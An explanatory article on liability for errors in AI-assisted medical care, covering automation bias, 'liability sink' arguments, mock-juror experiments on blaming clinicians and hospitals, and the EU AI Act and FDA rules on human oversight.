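Most uncaught errors do no lasting harm. If one in 20 uncaught errors injured a patient, a clinician who catches 20% of errors would injure about two patients in every 1,000, and one who catches 90% would injure about one in every 4,000. Even a very careful clinician would sometimes have to answer for an AI error. The less careful clinician would still have about a one-in-eight chance of treating 1,000 patients without injuring anyone. A single lawsuit is therefore poor evidence of how carefully a clinician usually checks.

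The AI's maker and the hospital can also reduce the number of errors that get through. If the maker halved the AI's error rate, the clinician who catches 20% of errors would miss 20 instead of 40. The same would happen if the hospital could raise her catch rate to 60%, perhaps by changing what the tool displays or how many outputs she has to check per hour.

### What each party could have known and changed

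People often confuse different kinds of accountability. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, the clinician's duty to review AI output, the hospital's duty to oversee its tools, and the vendor's duties for accuracy, updates and transparency. A clinician may have failed in her duty to review an output even if the hospital and vendor also failed in theirs.

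| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | How the patient looks, what the patient wants, what the record omits | The decision for this patient |
| Hospital | How often the tool is wrong locally, how staff respond, how busy they are | The alert threshold, the workflow, the staffing, whether to use the tool at all |
| Maker | Gaps in the training data, known types of error, results of tests with users | The model, the display, the instructions, later updates |

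Lawton and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The tool may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds without the clinician knowing. The maker could have measured accuracy for each group, and the hospital could have asked for the results before buying the tool. But if the recommendation was wrong because the patient often had low blood sugar, and the patient had just told the clinician so, the clinician was the one who could have known it was wrong.

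Automation bias makes it harder to say what a clinician could have done. The experienced breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed when using AI. The experiment also shows that the tool's failure was likely to mislead skilled readers, which a maker or hospital could have anticipated. The experiment cannot settle whether a predictable lapse is excusable, because that is a moral and legal question.

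### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she saw in accidents with automated systems. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about liability in healthcare. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine, and they fear that the clinician will become a "liability sink" who draws liability away from the people who designed, bought and approved the AI. Their argument rests on the choices open to an injured patient in England and Wales:

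- **Claim against the clinician.** The patient has to prove negligence, but this is a familiar kind of case that needs less evidence than the alternatives. The employer is automatically liable for the clinician's negligence, so there is someone who can pay.
- **Claim against the hospital for its own failings.** The patient might argue, for example, that the hospital trained its staff badly. It is usually harder to prove that such a failing caused the injury.
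- **Claim against the maker.** The patient has to identify a defect in the software and prove it, which may require costly experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. It also assesses defects at the time of supply, so later updates do not count.

A clinician who loses can try to recover part of the cost from the maker, but faces the same difficulties, and the maker's contract may rule this out. The EU has since extended its product liability law to cover software, as Lawton and colleagues hoped, but this does not change the law in England and Wales. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence claims, also warns of liability sinks, according to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*.

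The term "liability sink" is slightly misleading about money, because the clinician's employer usually pays. But the employer pays only after the clinician is found to be at fault, which can damage the clinician's career. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in serious incidents can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the incident can help them recover, but there may be little to learn if nobody can explain why the AI was wrong.

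Two parts of the argument are weaker. Most clinicians have far longer to question an AI recommendation than the Tesla drivers to whom Lawton and colleagues compare them, whose Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before a crash. Lawton and colleagues also predict that many clinicians will turn the AI off rather than accept the risk, but the US radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected fewer AI findings over time, even though they too could be sued.

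### Blame for following AI and for rejecting it

A physician may have to explain why she followed wrong AI advice without checking it or ignored advice that was right. Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague argued in 2025 that physicians face unrealistic expectations about when to rely on AI. In their view, assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025).

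English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if responsible colleagues in the same field would have done the same. *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, a 2026 article from the law firm Browne Jacobson, identifies AI's effect on this standard as a central issue. The test is hard to apply while professionals have no settled practice for overruling AI. Reader studies could show how many comparable clinicians would have accepted the same wrong output, but a court would still have to decide whether a common mistake is acceptable.

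Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study how they turn out. Researchers therefore ask people to judge invented cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported the first such experiment. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

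Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples from the US and Germany. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas lay juries usually decide such cases in the US. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
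|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor's dose raised participants' rating of the doctor by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose rather than a very high one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore judged a doctor more favourably for giving a very high dose on the AI's advice than for giving the standard dose against it.

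In the 2023 US sample, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. The pattern persisted, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but the effect of the AI's agreement was about a third as large as it had been earlier. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from changes in recruitment and wording. In the newer samples, participants no longer clearly preferred doctors who accepted unusual advice to those who rejected it.

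Both research teams conclude that liability law may encourage doctors to follow AI rather than deter them. That incentive is useful when the AI is right, but it gives a doctor a reason to accept standard advice that she suspects is wrong for her patient. Tobia and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that a sufficiently high risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive. None of the participants heard opposing experts or discussed the case with other jurors, so their ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts.

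### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest. The table shows how often jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

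| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but how negligent the mistake seemed depended on the AI's result. This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who looks again at an area the AI marked has a better chance of finding the bleed. Missing it after a correct alert can therefore be a more serious failure than missing it without AI.

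But jurors see only the dismissals that turned out badly. Suppose an AI marks 100 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and a radiologist dismisses 81 of the marks, 80 of them correctly. Only the one wrong dismissal can lead to this kind of lawsuit, and a jury that does not know about the other 80 may think she ignored a reliable warning. Bernstein believes people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and the experiment suggests that telling them about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists.

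A jury could consider a radiologist reckless for dismissing an AI tool's finding, even if radiologists who use the tool consider such dismissals routine. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that detects brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

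How the radiologist worked can also affect the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another invented case of a missed brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had interpreted it twice.

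Clinicians who interpret the scan before seeing the AI's output may also be less anchored by it, so the same workflow could reduce legal risk and make patients safer. But the clinician missed the bleed in both versions, so jurors were rewarding apparent diligence. A hospital that adopted a second reading only to impress jurors could spend time on it without finding more bleeds.

### When people blame the hospital

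Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, measured blame placed on the hospital rather than the clinician. In their first experiment, 299 people, most of them in the UK, rated the hospital's responsibility for an adverse event. The average rating was 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a physician worked with AI, and 4.67 when a physician worked alone.

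A second experiment, with 602 people, compared forms of collaboration. Higher numbers mean more responsibility or a greater likelihood of action against the hospital.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Physician and AI, "autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Physician and AI, "sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
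| Physician and AI, "interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration made people blame the hospital significantly less than when AI acted alone. It also made them less likely to complain, but its effect on legal action was not statistically significant. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, describes this collaboration as active and meaningful, in contrast to simply relying on the AI.

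The result gives hospitals a reason to make a physician's involvement visible, but a visibly involved physician may still miss errors. Choi and colleagues' measures also cover only the hospital, so they do not show whether the blame disappeared or moved to the physician. If it moved, the arrangement that best protects the hospital's reputation could also create the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

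People seem more willing to hold a hospital responsible when no clinician checks the AI. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a 2025 survey about children's scans, 110 of 146 respondents agreed that the hospital should be responsible for wrong results if it used AI without human supervision.

### The case for keeping responsibility with the professional

A harmed patient needs someone who knows the case and can explain it. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026) thought the doctor always has to check and added, "The AI is not responsible; that’s just a tool." If responsibility were spread too widely, each party could blame another.

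Clinicians might also take less care if they could blame the software. Some respondents to *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a 2025 survey in Wales, feared that clinicians would blame AI for their own mistakes. This concern is reasonable for errors that effort can prevent, such as when a nurse closes an alert without looking at the patient. Holding the clinician liable does much less good if they checked properly and the output gave no sign of being wrong.

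Clinicians disagree about who should be held responsible when AI-assisted care goes wrong. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), 38% of the junior doctors would hold the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI. 48% would hold the clinician responsible together with the hospital, the developer or both, and 14% would hold only the hospital and the developer responsible. None would hold the developer solely responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which 41% of European radiologists expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

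In a JAMA essay published in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla challenge the assumption that a clinician should oversee the AI at all. They expect AI to be ready to perform some medical tasks alone by 2030 and argue that human oversight could make care worse where AI consistently outperforms people, Medical Economics reports. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, so both have an interest in the question. If they are right about a particular task, keeping a clinician involved mainly to take responsibility would harm patients. Without that clinician, the hospital or the AI's maker would have to answer for mistakes.

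### Giving clinicians more control

Lawton and colleagues would rather change the AI's role than leave clinicians to accept or reject its recommendations. For the patient with diabetes, the tool could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment. The clinician and the patient would discuss these predictions and choose a treatment together. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would then accept liability more readily, because they would understand the decision and have real control over it.

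*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project tested such designs in simulated consultations. NHS clinicians and actors playing patients discussed whether to start insulin or whether to have a caesarean section. A simulated AI tool helped the clinicians in one of six ways. Some versions only presented information, and others recommended a decision. In another, the AI dealt with the patient outside the consultation, and the clinician later approved or vetoed the decision.

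Each clinician used three of the six versions, chosen at random. The researchers then interviewed the clinicians and asked the actors who they thought would be responsible if a patient came to harm. They also asked other clinicians to read the transcripts and judge whether the decisions were appropriate, much as the Bolam test relies on the judgement of professional peers.

The clinicians and the actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, and both groups worried about disagreements between the clinician and the AI. The researchers conclude that preserving clinicians' autonomy is crucial. The two groups' agreement is good evidence of what people expect, but not of what a court would decide. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has a stated interest in helping clinicians manage the risks they face.

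Giving clinicians more control over a decision does not necessarily help them recognise errors. Nursing students and nurses still made worse judgements when they saw misleading percentages or annotations instead of recommendations. A clinician may discuss a wrong prediction at length with her patient, feel in control, and still choose the wrong treatment.

### Sharing the cost of harm

Under enterprise liability, the organisation that runs an activity pays for the harm it causes, whether or not an employee was at fault. A patient injured after AI-assisted care would claim against the hospital without proving that a particular nurse was negligent. If the software was defective, the hospital could then try to recover money from its maker.

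If the hospital pays for injuries, it has a financial reason to look for patterns in how staff use AI. It can compare thousands of decisions and discover, for example, that staff accept too many wrong outputs at night, whereas a nurse sees only her own cases. But the hospital may also avoid a useful tool because of the legal risk, or have little power to make a large software company share the cost.

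Risk pooling would spread the cost further. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for an insurance scheme covering clinicians and software companies. The scheme would pay for harm from AI, with contributions based on actuarial estimates of the risk. Patients could receive compensation sooner because they would not have to wait for the parties to settle who was to blame.

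How the scheme sets contributions would affect safety. If every company paid the same amount per patient, a company that halved its tool's errors would save nothing. If contributions depended on the number of errors that reach patients, better software and better checking would both reduce what a company pays. This would require reliable figures on how clinicians and AI perform together, which hospitals rarely collect.

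Careless clinicians could still face discipline under either arrangement. A hospital could pay the patient while a professional regulator investigated a doctor who had ignored obvious signs of illness. Separating compensation from discipline would let a patient receive money even if nobody had acted badly.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act places duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. For clinical AI, the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic.

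The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight, which require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch, so a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which gives a regulator some basis for demanding more.

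The duties of deployers appear on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A hospital would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider about problems;
- suspend use and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it;
- report serious incidents immediately;
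- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell affected workers before introducing a system at the workplace.

The word "support" matters because training alone does not give a nurse time to check an alert. The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short for legal purposes. In England, for comparison, an injured patient usually has three years to start a negligence claim. A hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might be unable to show what the AI had displayed.

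These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another firm, Gleiss Lutz, says EU legislators rejected a proposal to remove most medical devices from the Act's direct requirements.

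That may still change, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for devices that use AI. The committee, whose position is not yet law, also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

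The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Its 2026 guidance keeps an exemption that depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of the software's advice. The 2022 version warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single specific answer or when a clinician has to act urgently. The guidance does not determine who pays for an injury, but like the usual rule on liability, it is based on the assumption that clinicians can check the advice. If they cannot do so in practice, patients lose the protection of that review, and the FDA may not have assessed the software either.

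In the UK, the Bolam test, the Consumer Protection Act and the NHS England guidance together leave the clinician as the easiest target for a claim. But they don't stop a hospital from promising to support its staff, or from negotiating a contract under which the AI's maker shares the cost of claims.

### What the evidence supports asking of each party

The human-factors evidence is most useful for identifying who can prevent a particular kind of error.

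| Party | Relevant finding | What it supports asking |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Misleading output can make clinicians worse at cases they handle well alone | Test clinicians and AI together, and report the results when the AI is wrong |
| Maker | A tool's accuracy can vary between hospitals and groups of patients | Disclose error rates and known gaps in the data |
| Hospital | The share of alerts that are correct depends on local patients and settings | Measure local error rates before and after introducing the tool |
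| Hospital | Clinicians differ in how they respond to AI, and their responses can change | Monitor what staff accept and re-check a sample independently |
| Clinician | Clinicians often recognise implausible advice and have information the AI lacks | Compare the output with the patient and act on obvious conflicts |

Little evidence supports asking clinicians to catch every error. Clinicians missed some even when they were experienced, trained or unhurried. It is more reasonable to ask a clinician to examine a patient who looks ill despite a low risk score than to ask her to detect a hidden fault in the model.

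Hospitals also have to allow enough time for the checks they expect. If a radiologist has to interpret 20 scans an hour with AI, each scan gets an average of three minutes, including any checking. AHRQ points out that clinicians may review AI output less carefully to gain the time it is supposed to save. A hospital that plans its staffing around those savings therefore has weak grounds for blaming a clinician who doesn't check everything thoroughly.

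Turning these findings into duties requires value judgements. Suppose an independent second check costs £5 per patient and stops 20 errors in every 1,000 patients, one of which would have caused an injury. The hospital would spend £5,000 to prevent one injury. Researchers can estimate the cost and the number of injuries prevented, but those estimates cannot settle whether the hospital owes its patients that check or should spend the money on another nurse.

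Deciding who should pay when an error was predictable but nobody was careless requires a similar judgement. One view is that people should pay only for harm they caused through fault. Another is that those who profit from a tool, or save money by using it, should pay for its predictable errors. The second view supports making toolmakers and hospitals pay, and it fits the evidence that they control much of what determines how many errors reach patients. Someone who gives more weight to personal fault could accept that evidence and still reject the conclusion.

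Whichever view a legal system adopts, a fair investigation needs a record of what happened. A hospital should be able to tell which version of the software was running, what it displayed and when, and what the clinician decided before and after seeing it. It should also keep a record when the AI raises no alert, so that an investigator can see whether a low risk score reassured the clinician.
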